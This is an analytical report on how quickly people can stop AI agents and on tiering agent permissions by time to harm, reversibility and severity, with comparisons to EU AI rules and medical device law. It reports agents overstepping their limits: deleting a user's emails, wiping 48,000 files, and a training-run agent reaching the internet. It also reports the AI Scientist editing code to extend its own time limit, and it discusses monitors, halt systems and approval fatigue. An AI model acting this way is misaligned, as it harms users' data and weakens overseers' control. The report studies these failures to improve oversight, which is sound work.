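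Accounts of the damage differ. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. Some of the emails may have been recoverable, since a note in one of the agent's commands referred to moving messages to the trash.

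Yue was already watching the agent, so better monitoring would hardly have helped. The problem was stopping it, because her chat messages, like any written instruction, left its access to the mailbox intact. Revoking its mailbox key would have stopped it, provided she could do that from her phone. An operator who wants to rely on a short stopping time has to test it from wherever the responsible person is likely to be.

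### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

The second incident happened too fast for any human supervisor to intervene. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that a developer's copy of Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The figures come from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

The fullest account is *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The developer was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options, and had asked the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk. When the agent cleared out the old test environment, it followed the junctions and deleted the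 real files as well. It deleted about 55,550 files, including about 7,300 that it was supposed to delete. The developer learned of the mistake afterwards, from the agent's own message.

The working files disappeared at about 470 a second. Someone who noticed within ten seconds and pressed a stop button five seconds later would still have lost about 7,000 of them. In fact, detection alone took longer than the whole deletion, so the time to intervene exceeded the time to harm even without counting the time needed to make a decision.

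The same clean-up also damaged the developer's records in Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files so they can be restored. InternetUA reports that Git's list of file names survived but the stored contents and history did not. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* likewise describes the file history as unrecoverable. A copy on another machine, which many Reddit users recommended, would not have slowed the deletion but would have made it much less serious. When no one can intervene in time, only safeguards already in place when the agent acts are useful.

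Both agents had worked well until conditions changed. Yue's failed when it moved from a test inbox to a much larger one, and the developer's failed when it encountered junctions after ten successful jobs. A run of successes is therefore weak evidence that an operator doesn't need a way to intervene.

### A halt within 35 seconds

Developers can make the stopping step much shorter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). When monitoring software finds a problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Stopping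 a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests until it is working again.

The improvement is large compared with an incident at OpenAI two months earlier, which Stan (2026) describes in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a way to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the employee had ordered a halt when acknowledging the alert, and it had taken 35 seconds, the agent would have been offline less than 16 minutes after its first successful query.

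Detection would have taken most of those 16 minutes, and a faster halt does not shorten it. The 35 seconds also covers only stopping the model's output, not repairing anything the agent has already done, and a command that is already running may continue without the model. At the speed of the Windows deletion, an agent would delete about 16,000 files in 35 seconds. The same delay would hardly matter in the wrong-price case, which lasted five minutes. Control Room covers research jobs, while OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements, so a shop that uses an OpenAI model cannot count on its own agent being halted within 35 seconds.

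### When a person would be too slow

A short time to harm has so far been a reason to give the agent less autonomy, but it can also be a reason to give it more. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and a stationary car is 20 metres ahead. The moving car needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, which leaves six metres, or 0.4 seconds, in which to start braking. An automatic brake can react in that time, but a surprised driver is too slow. The car would crash if it had to wait for approval before braking.

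*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) recommends evaluating automation first by how it affects the people who work with it, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. The paper generally favours leaving risky decisions with a person, but accepts a high level of automation where a person would have too little time to respond. One intermediate level on its scale of automation gives the person a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. This works only if the person can understand the situation in that time. Ten seconds may be enough to review a refund, but half a second is too short to assess an imminent collision.

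*Situation-Adaptive Autonomy for Time-Critical Takeoff Decisions* (2000), by the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki, uses probability theory to compare leaving a decision to the pilot with leaving it to the computer. When an aircraft engine fails during take-off, the pilot must either brake or continue. Above a certain speed, known as V1, the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway. Inagaki found that neither the pilot nor the computer was the better choice in every situation, and who should decide can change within seconds. If the warning comes early, the pilot has time to judge whether it is genuine. Close to V1, hesitation can be as dangerous as a wrong choice, so there is a case for letting the computer decide. Inagaki and his colleagues also proposed a level of automation in which the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it at once, so that the person cannot veto the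 action but is not taken by surprise.

The two readings of urgency conflict less than they seem to, because they measure time to harm from different starting points. In the pricing example, the harm begins with the agent's action, and the shop loses very little by waiting for approval. In the braking example, the harm is already approaching and will occur if the agent waits. An operator should therefore estimate the time to harm twice, once for a wrong action and once for no action. If a person could decide before inaction causes harm, the agent can ask for approval.

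If the harm would arrive sooner, asking amounts to doing nothing, and the decision depends on how often the agent is wrong and what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's action is unnecessary. Acting without approval is better when

p × cost of an unnecessary action < (1 − p) × cost of doing nothing

Suppose the shop's agent notices unusual sales of the coffee machine and could take it off sale for the 15 minutes an employee needs to respond. If the alarm is false, the shop loses perhaps $20 in ordinary profit. If the price is wrong, the pause saves 15 minutes of losses at $300 a minute, or $4,500. The pause is worthwhile even if 99 alarms in 100 are false, because the average loss per alarm is about $20 (0.99 × $20) and the average saving is $45 (0.01 × $4,500). The urgency does not justify letting the agent choose a new price, because a second wrong price could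 start the losses again. The best candidates for autonomy in an emergency are narrow protective actions that do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary.

Estimating p is the hard part, because a general-purpose agent meets situations that nobody has tested, whereas automatic brakes perform one task that engineers can test over millions of kilometres. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a benchmark from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents went beyond what their users had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers built the tasks around situations likely to lead agents to overstep, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. Agents that completed more tasks were no better at staying within their authority, so an operator cannot assume that a capable agent will do so in an emergency.

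Urgency is also easy to fake. A customer can write that a refund has to go out within the minute, and an agent that has extra powers in emergencies might believe it. The shop should grant these powers based on something it measures itself, such as the number of sales per minute, and ignore claims of urgency in messages.

Autonomy can also lengthen the time needed to intervene. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that people who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent and can lose the skills needed to take over. An employee who has seen 200 false price alarms will probably take longer to respond to the next one. The shop therefore has to keep measuring its response times after giving the agent more freedom, for instance by setting a wrong price on a test product without warning and timing the response.

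### Speed and irreversibility in the EU Code of Practice

Regulators have begun to use both criteria for AI models as a whole. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. These companies have to identify their models' "systemic risks", meaning dangers to a whole society or market, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control over a model.

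Appendix 1 lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility appear in a separate list of six "contributing" characteristics. A risk can therefore be systemic without being fast or irreversible, and having both characteristics is not enough to make it systemic.

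The Code defines "high velocity" as a risk that can materialise rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations". This definition is close to the inequality because it compares the speed of the harm with the speed of the response and sets no limit in minutes or days. The Code's definition of irreversibility includes both permanent changes and lasting ones that would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to put right.

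The Code does not explain how to weigh the two characteristics, or how many of the six a risk should have. It says companies should interpret any ambiguity in the appendix in light of the probability and severity of the harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. It also treats speed only as something that makes a risk worse. That is reasonable in a list of dangers, but an operator who used the list to set an agent's permissions would find no allowance for an automatic brake.

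## The argument for tiering autonomy by both criteria

The case for sorting an agent's actions by time to harm and reversibility has six premises:

1. Agents will make some mistakes.
2. A mistake that people undo in time costs less than one they don't.
3. Human review is scarce and should go where it saves the most.
4. People can judge, before the agent acts, how fast and how reversible the harm would be.
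5. People can judge actions one at a time.
6. Harm that comes later leaves more chance to stop it.

If all six premises hold, an operator should let the agent act alone where the harm from a mistake would be slow and easy to undo, and reserve human review for actions whose harm would be fast or permanent. Premise 3 is the reason for dividing actions into tiers, since an operator with unlimited careful reviewers could check everything. This section tests the first three premises, and later sections test the others.

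### Agents will make some mistakes

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that agents sometimes fail. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* calls failure a normal part of agentic systems, because an agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. One of the paper's examples is the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

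Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it misjudges how far an action reaches, someone has planted instructions in what it reads, or it has a goal of its own. The company says it does not currently see agents acting on goals of their own in practice. In one case based on its incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A more capable model would not necessarily have known which job the user meant, though it might have asked.

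The premise requires only that the error rate be above zero. The size of the error rate matters a great deal for the later steps, but a lower rate doesn't make an agent proportionally safer if its supervisors become complacent.

### Option value

Premise 2 is less obvious than it sounds, because undoing a mistake can cost more than the mistake did. For example, a shop might spend more than $2 writing to a customer to recover a $2 overpayment. But the shop can always leave such a mistake alone, so being able to undo it never makes that particular mistake more expensive.

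Economists have studied the value of being able to change one's mind. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher summarise the result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002). There is a reason to delay, even when delay has a cost, if the future benefits are uncertain, the choice is all or nothing, and waiting could bring information.

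Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, calculates how strong that reason is in a two-period model. A developer will learn in the second period whether the land would have been worth more undeveloped. Building at once is worthwhile only if the extra gain in the first period exceeds the expected loss from cases where the developer would want the land back. That expected loss is the option value of waiting, which economists often call quasi-option value.

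Suppose the shop's agent could send an email that gains $10 with probability 0.6 and loses $10 otherwise. Sending it now is worth $2 on average (0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10). If an employee first finds out which case applies, at a cost of $1, and sends the email only if it will gain money, the average value is $5 (0.6 × $10 − $1). Waiting costs $1 and avoids an expected loss of $4, which is the option value.

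Now suppose the action is one the shop can undo, and that a bad result costs c in total, including any harm done before the shop undoes it. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × c = 6 − 0.4c

Acting first beats waiting, which is worth $5, whenever c is below $2.50. The agent should therefore ask first unless mistakes are cheap enough to undo. Time to harm also affects c. If restoring an old price costs 50 cents of staff time but the shop loses $7.50 before anyone restores it, c is $8 and the agent should have asked.

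*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) formalises a similar rule for software agents. An action is reversible within a budget k if the agent can undo its outcomes at a cost of at most k. If no acceptable budget is enough, the agent can pass the decision to a person. The paper also has an optimistic measure that counts only the lowest-cost successful way to undo the action. For a mistaken refund, that would be the case where the customer returns the money when asked, which the shop can't count on.

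Waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything from it, as Graham-Tomasi notes. If the employee in the example approves the email without checking, the shop loses $1 from the delay and sends the email anyway, so the approval gate reduces the value of the action from $2 to $1.

Economists later disagreed about whether the prospect of learning favours caution when a choice is a matter of degree, such as how much land to build on. Some found conditions under which it does not. Narain and colleagues argue that the effect holds widely and that the real exceptions are rather special. The dispute matters little for approval gates, since an employee usually either approves an email or doesn't.

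### The expected loss from one action

To decide where review saves the most, an operator needs to estimate what each kind of action would lose without it. Let p be the probability that the action is a mistake, q the chance that people undo the mistake in time, H the harm if they don't, and C the cost of undoing it. The expected loss per action is

p × [(1 − q) × H + q × C]

Suppose 1% of actions result in a mistake that costs $50 if someone undoes it in time and $10,000 otherwise. The expected loss is about $5.48 per action if staff undo 95% of mistakes in time, and $100 if they undo none.

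About 91% of the $5.48 comes from the few mistakes that nobody undoes in time. Halving the cost of undoing would reduce the loss only to $5.24, while raising q from 0.95 to 0.99 would reduce it to $1.50. An operator with a limited budget should therefore usually spend on faster alerts or more reliable backups before cheaper repairs.

Both criteria enter through q. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, use a close equivalent of q. They adapt the formula banks use to estimate loan losses, replacing the share of a loan that the bank recovers with the chance of detecting a harmful action in time multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected. If the shop detects 97% of mistakes in time and can remedy 98% of those, q is about 0.95. The best reason for using both criteria is that the two chances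 are multiplied, so a perfect backup doesn't help a shop that notices a mistake too late, and an instant alert doesn't help if nobody can undo the mistake.

Under the same formula, complacency can cancel nearly all of the benefit of a more accurate model. If a new model halves the error rate to 0.5%, but staff relax and q falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the expected loss is $5.23.

Putting averages into the formula can greatly understate the expected loss, because p and q tend to get worse together. Suppose the shop is quiet nine days out of ten, with an error rate of 0.5% and a q of 0.99. On the tenth day it holds a big sale, when unusual orders push the error rate to 5.5% and the staff are so busy that q drops to 0.59. The averages are still 1% and 0.95, but the expected loss is about $23 per action instead of $5.48. Nagaraj and Lee simulated an attack that made harmful actions both more likely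 and harder to remedy, and found that the expected loss was 2.1 times what the separate averages implied. Their parameters are invented, but the error goes in the same direction whenever p and q worsen together, which suggests tightening permissions on the days when staff are busiest.

### Is human review scarce?

Review is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the condition for software that reads financial documents. In the shop's terms, if L is the average loss from a mistake, k the cost of a review and r the error rate that remains after it, review pays when

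(p − r) × L > k

Suppose a careful review takes two minutes, costs $1 in wages and catches nine mistakes in ten, so that r is 0.1%. For the action that nobody can undo in time, L is $10,000 and the review saves $90. For the action that staff can undo 95% of the time, L is $547.50 and the review saves $4.93. Both savings exceed the $1 cost of the review, so a shop with plenty of careful reviewers should check both actions. The case for tiers depends on the assumption that reviewers can't stay careful when they have to check everything.

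There is fairly good evidence that people can't review every approval request carefully. People have long accepted requests without reading them, and the tendency to do this after many requests is called approval fatigue. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 in which few users paid attention to permission screens when installing software, and people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar ones. With agents, the request may also lack the information needed to judge the action.

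Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests they read those more closely, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

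Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

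Anthropic was arguing for its classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a shop employee would. People with something to lose would therefore probably do better than 13.6%. The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to explain this way, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

Other studies found similar problems outside Anthropic's experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a script called setup.py, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*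 (2026), participants wrote 140 permission rules in advance, 114 of which only told the agent to ask for approval. Even so, 148 actions that overstepped the task went ahead, and users had approved 133 of them. Banning access to private data outright would have blocked all the overreach in that category without blocking anything the task required.

People do not always focus their review where it would help most. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. This suggests that people review what is easy to review, although complex tasks are not always more dangerous.

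### More review can prevent less harm

Approval fatigue makes each request less useful as more are added. Suppose the shop's agent takes 40 irreversible actions a day, with an expected loss of $100 each, and 400 reversible ones, with an expected loss of $5.48 each. Reviewers catch 17% of mistakes in their first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. If only the irreversible actions need approval, review prevents about $680 of losses a day. If all 440 actions need approval and arrive in a random order, reviewers do eleven times the work and prevent about $390.

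Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simulation of 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. In one version, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it cannot show that real ones do. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, while Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

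Companies have drawn the same conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft told a US government consultation that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers, and that Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

A classifier could review actions without getting tired, and if it caught 89% of mistakes, human attention might no longer be the bottleneck. With the losses above, the 11% it missed would still cost an average of $11 per irreversible action and 60 cents per reversible one, so the shop should still use whatever human review it has on the irreversible actions first. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%, mostly because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic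 still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Premise 3 therefore still holds, in a slightly different form. Automated review that uses few resources reduces the overall need for human review, but it doesn't change which actions need human review most.

### Does only prevention work against irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee go further than the tiering argument in the first chapter of their monograph, where they present a proof that no amount of review or reversibility can replace prevention against irreversible harm. They define prevention as making the harmful action impossible. If this were true without qualification, approval gates would be useless for exactly the actions that tiering would assign to them.

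The proof concerns the worst cases instead of the average. Its measure is expected shortfall, which at the 99% level is the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Suppose a catastrophic action, such as an irrevocable payment to the wrong account, happens in a session with probability P and always costs at least θ. If the agent remains able to take this action, then

expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, P / 0.01)

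In the paper's example, θ is $50,000 and P is about 0.0059, so the worst 1% of sessions lose at least $29,700 on average. The company tolerates only $2,500. Since neither review nor reversibility appears in the formula, spending more on them cannot lower this minimum, and the company has to stop allowing the agent to take the action.

Review is missing from the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume that the loss from catastrophic actions depends only on prevention. Their proof then sets review and reversibility to be unlimited, which reduces every other loss to zero and leaves the catastrophic loss unchanged. The assumption is reasonable for reversibility, since catastrophic actions are irreversible by definition. For review, it holds only if the reviewer looks at the action after it has happened. An approval gate stops the action beforehand, so it is prevention in the ordinary sense.

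Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this in their limitations. If review can block the action with probability b, the bound shrinks to (1 − b) times its former size, and review can partly substitute for prevention. They call the clean result a claim about how a particular system is built, which someone has to defend for each system. In their simulation earlier in the chapter, a reviewer blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines. More review then reduces the chance of a catastrophe to an acceptable level, while more reversibility has no effect on that chance.

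The $29,700 is only a lower bound. The simulated loss in the worst 1% of sessions was about $148,000, because many catastrophic actions cost far more than $50,000. A gate would have to block about 98.3% of catastrophic actions to reduce that loss to $2,500, even if the agent caused no other losses. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, and its human testers blocked 13.6%. These rates come from a different task, and the dollar amounts are illustrative, but they suggest that an ordinary approval gate would block far too few catastrophic actions.

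Total risk also depends on the number of sessions. In the simulation, review alone could not reduce the chance of a catastrophe below about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions. At that rate, a company with a million sessions a year would have about 660 catastrophes.

The theorem therefore shows how effective approval gates must be when a single failure is intolerable, not that they are useless against irreversible harm. A gate is a sensible check on a $200 refund from the shop, but the shop should not give the agent a tool that can erase every customer record at once, because a gate is a poor check on that tool. The monograph's later chapters extend the analysis to groups of agents that fail together.

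### From the argument to the tiers

Tiers based on the two criteria should also account for H. Without it, a rule that allows whatever people can undo in time and requires approval for everything else would allow some actions that should need approval and require approval for some that should not.

Suppose 1% of the agent's thank-you emails to customers contain an embarrassing typo, and each typo costs the shop $20 in goodwill. Nobody can recall the emails, so q is 0 and the expected loss is 20 cents per email. Now suppose the agent also updates the shop's payment system, and 1% of the updates are faulty. Staff undo 95% of the faulty updates in time, at $50 each, and the rest cost $1 million each, so the expected loss is about $500 per update. The mostly reversible update has an expected loss about 2,500 times that of the irreversible email, yet the simple rule would block the email and allow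 the update.

Severity must therefore be a third criterion. Several proposals already include it in some form. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by how well people can recover from them. It warns that an action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it, and that its classes do not replace an assessment of severity. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort actions by reversibility and impact. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the probability that a tool call is wrong by the severity of the consequences, and chooses among six responses, including running the call in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and asking the user to clarify.

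Adding severity to the two criteria gives the following tiers.

| What staff can do about a mistake | Minor harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Undo it before the harm arrives | Allowed: editing a draft | Allowed with notice: changing a price while the sales alert works |
| Undo it, but only after the harm arrives | Allowed: changing the price of a $4 cable | Allowed after approval: changing the price of a coffee machine when staff only read a daily report |
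| Not undo it, but still prevent the harm | Allowed: emailing the wrong date for next month's sale | Allowed with notice: emailing every customer a discount code that staff can cancel |
| Neither | Allowed: sending a thank-you email | Allowed after approval, or forbidden if one missed mistake would be intolerable: erasing all customer records |

The discount code shows why time to harm should be a criterion alongside reversibility and severity. Nobody can recall the emails, and a 90% discount could ruin the shop, so a rule based only on reversibility and severity would require approval. But customers need time to read their email and place orders, so an employee who sees the notice within a few minutes can prevent most of the harm by cancelling the code. If nobody reads notices in the evening, the same email needs approval after closing time.

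Every entry in the minor column is the same. Time to harm and reversibility matter only once the harm is serious enough to be worth a person's attention, so an operator should assess severity first. This assumes that minor harms don't add up to a serious one, which may not be true when an agent causes thousands of them.

It also assumes that the operator counts everyone's losses. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop may only have to apologize, but a customer hiding from a violent former partner could lose far more. A shop that estimates H from its own losses will put that email in the minor column and let the agent send it without asking.

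## How medical device rules treat urgency and permanent harm

A shop that grades its own agent can overlook its customers' losses, but makers of medical devices have less freedom to overlook harm to patients, because regulators set the rules for classifying a product by the harm it could do. Products in higher classes face more scrutiny before sale. The EU has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and a device's class determines whether its maker must bring in an independent assessor, as Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules on EU Medical and In Vitro* explains. The US has three classes. Urgency and permanence both affect a device's class, but the rules rarely treat them as separate criteria.

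### The international matrix for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts medical programs that are not part of a machine into four categories, with category IV having the highest impact. The category depends on the patient's condition and on how directly the software's output leads to action.

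| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The rows partly reflect how fast a disease progresses. A critical condition is sometimes time critical, a serious one usually progresses moderately, and a non-serious one progresses slowly and predictably. The columns partly reflect how soon somebody acts on the output. Software that treats or diagnoses leads to action immediately or in the near term, while software that only informs does not. Software that only lists treatment options for a fast-moving, deadly disease therefore falls in Category II.

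IMDRF includes permanence in the patient's condition, so it has no row or column of its own. A condition is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death or long-term disability, and it can be serious if timely treatment limits "long term irreversible consequences".

IMDRF considers how fast a disease progresses because slower progression gives the user a chance to detect a wrong recommendation. It also treats a serious condition as critical if the software's users are laypeople without a specialist's support, presumably because laypeople are less likely to notice an error.

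The matrix is not law, and IMDRF said regulators would have to do more work before using it as law. Still, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows it on its website, and EU guidance on medical software borrows it.

The follow-up, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), supplements the matrix without replacing it. It lists questions for manufacturers rather than defining categories. Several of these questions separate factors that the matrix combined: whether the user has adequate time to review the basis for the output, whether harm could follow soon after the output or only much later, and whether a decision could cause an irreversible deterioration.

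In one of IMDRF's examples, a program searches health records for people with prediabetes and shows doctors only the patients who score above a threshold. The doctors have plenty of time to review those patients, and an error is unlikely to cause irreversible harm. But they never see the patients below the threshold, so a missed case could lead to harm much later. Permission tiers have the same weakness, since reviewers cannot catch mistakes in actions that never reach them for approval.

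IMDRF also suggests assuming that the software will fail, because experts disagree on how to estimate the probability of failure. In the formula for expected loss, this means setting p to 1. The shop could do the same to rank its agent's tools by what an average mistake costs, as long as the agent doesn't make far more mistakes with one tool than with another. It couldn't estimate its total losses this way, because they depend on p.

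### Permanence in EU and US law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies most medical software under Rule 11. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or "an irreversible deterioration of a person's state of health".

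Read literally, the rule ranks permanence above severity. Software would fall in class III if a wrong decision could leave a patient with slight but permanent hearing loss, but only in class IIb if the worst result were a severe rash that healed after two weeks in hospital.

Rule 11 addresses urgency in a separate clause on monitoring. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. The clause does not place any software in class III.

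Rule 11 relies on the distinction between reversible and irreversible harm to health, whereas Article 7 of the AI Act forbids the Commission from treating any harm to health as easily reversible. The difference makes sense because Article 7 helps decide whether a use of AI belongs on the high-risk list, while Rule 11 has to rank products that nearly all affect health. If Rule 11 also treated all harm to health as hard to reverse, reversibility could not help rank those products.

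Rule 11 may soon change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed lower classes for some devices, including software. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the main benefit for makers is that they would no longer need an outside assessment. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the proposal. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The current rule applies until a new law takes effect.

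US regulators use three recall classes to grade defects in products already on sale. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to health. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, and products with only a remote probability of causing serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to harm health. Class II therefore groups reversible harms with permanent harms that are unlikely to happen, roughly as an expected-loss formula would.

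The recall classes don't mention injuries that are permanent but trivial, such as a faint scar. FDA's separate rules for compulsory device recalls define serious harm to include significant injuries that are permanent or long-lasting, and exclude those that are temporary, reasonably reversible and not life-threatening. Under that definition, a faint scar would probably not be significant enough to count as serious harm.

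### Classifying two products

Suppose a company sells software that analyses a stroke patient's brain scan to determine whether a clot or a bleed caused the stroke. A drug that dissolves clots can kill a patient whose stroke was caused by a bleed. Under the IMDRF matrix, the condition is critical and the output is a diagnosis that the doctor acts on at once, so the software is in Category IV. In the EU, a wrong answer could lead to death, so Rule 11 puts the software in class III. In the US, it counts as a medical device because it analyses a medical image.

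A second company sells an app that photographs a patient's mild eczema every week and shows the doctor whether the patches are growing. Mild eczema changes slowly and doctors can manage it well, so the condition is non-serious. The app only informs the doctor, which puts it in Category I. Under Rule 11 it starts in class IIa, because the doctor uses the information to decide on treatment, and it stays there because a wrong decision would be unlikely to do serious or lasting harm. It is also a device in the US, because FDA counts skin photographs taken for a medical purpose as medical images.

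| | Stroke software | Eczema app |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Critical | Non-serious |
| Use of the output | Diagnosis, with immediate action | Information for a later visit |
| IMDRF category | IV | I |
| EU class | III | IIa |
| Counts as a device in the US | Yes | Yes |

A small change in a program's purpose can change its classification. If the first program only moved suspected strokes to the top of a specialist's queue, it would drive care instead of diagnosing, so it would drop to Category III, and EU guidance would put it in class IIb. If the eczema app judged whether a mole was cancerous, it would move up to Category IV, though the camera and much of the code could stay the same. IMDRF therefore treats two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices.

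### When a doctor's review does not count as a safeguard

Some medical software in the US is not legally a device, so its maker can sell it without FDA's permission. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, sets four conditions for this exemption, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a test result or a published guideline, and it must support a health professional's decision. The fourth condition, known as Criterion 4, is that the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, which allows the professional's judgement to replace the regulator's.

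FDA doesn't accept that substitute when a decision is urgent, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. It also warns that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The only evidence it cites for this is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, which is thin support for a claim about doctors. But a lack of time would keep doctors from checking a recommendation even without automation bias.

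The examples in the guidance show that urgency can determine whether software must meet device requirements. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid these requirements, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. FDA makes a similar distinction between software that recommends care for chronic back pain and software that does so for a sudden back injury that may need immediate treatment.

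Software can fail Criterion 4 even when the doctor has ample time to consider its output. In another example, software ranks treatments for depression. It fails because it doesn't give the doctor the full studies behind the ranking or show which ones best match the patient.

Since January 2026, FDA's guidance has treated urgent software as failing the fourth condition, on independent review. The previous version, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) summarises, treated it as failing the third, on supporting a professional's decision. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to urgent software remains the same. The change does make the reasoning clearer, because the problem with urgency is its effect on the reviewer. FDA initially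 left a few references to urgency under the third condition, then removed them in a corrected version on 29 January.

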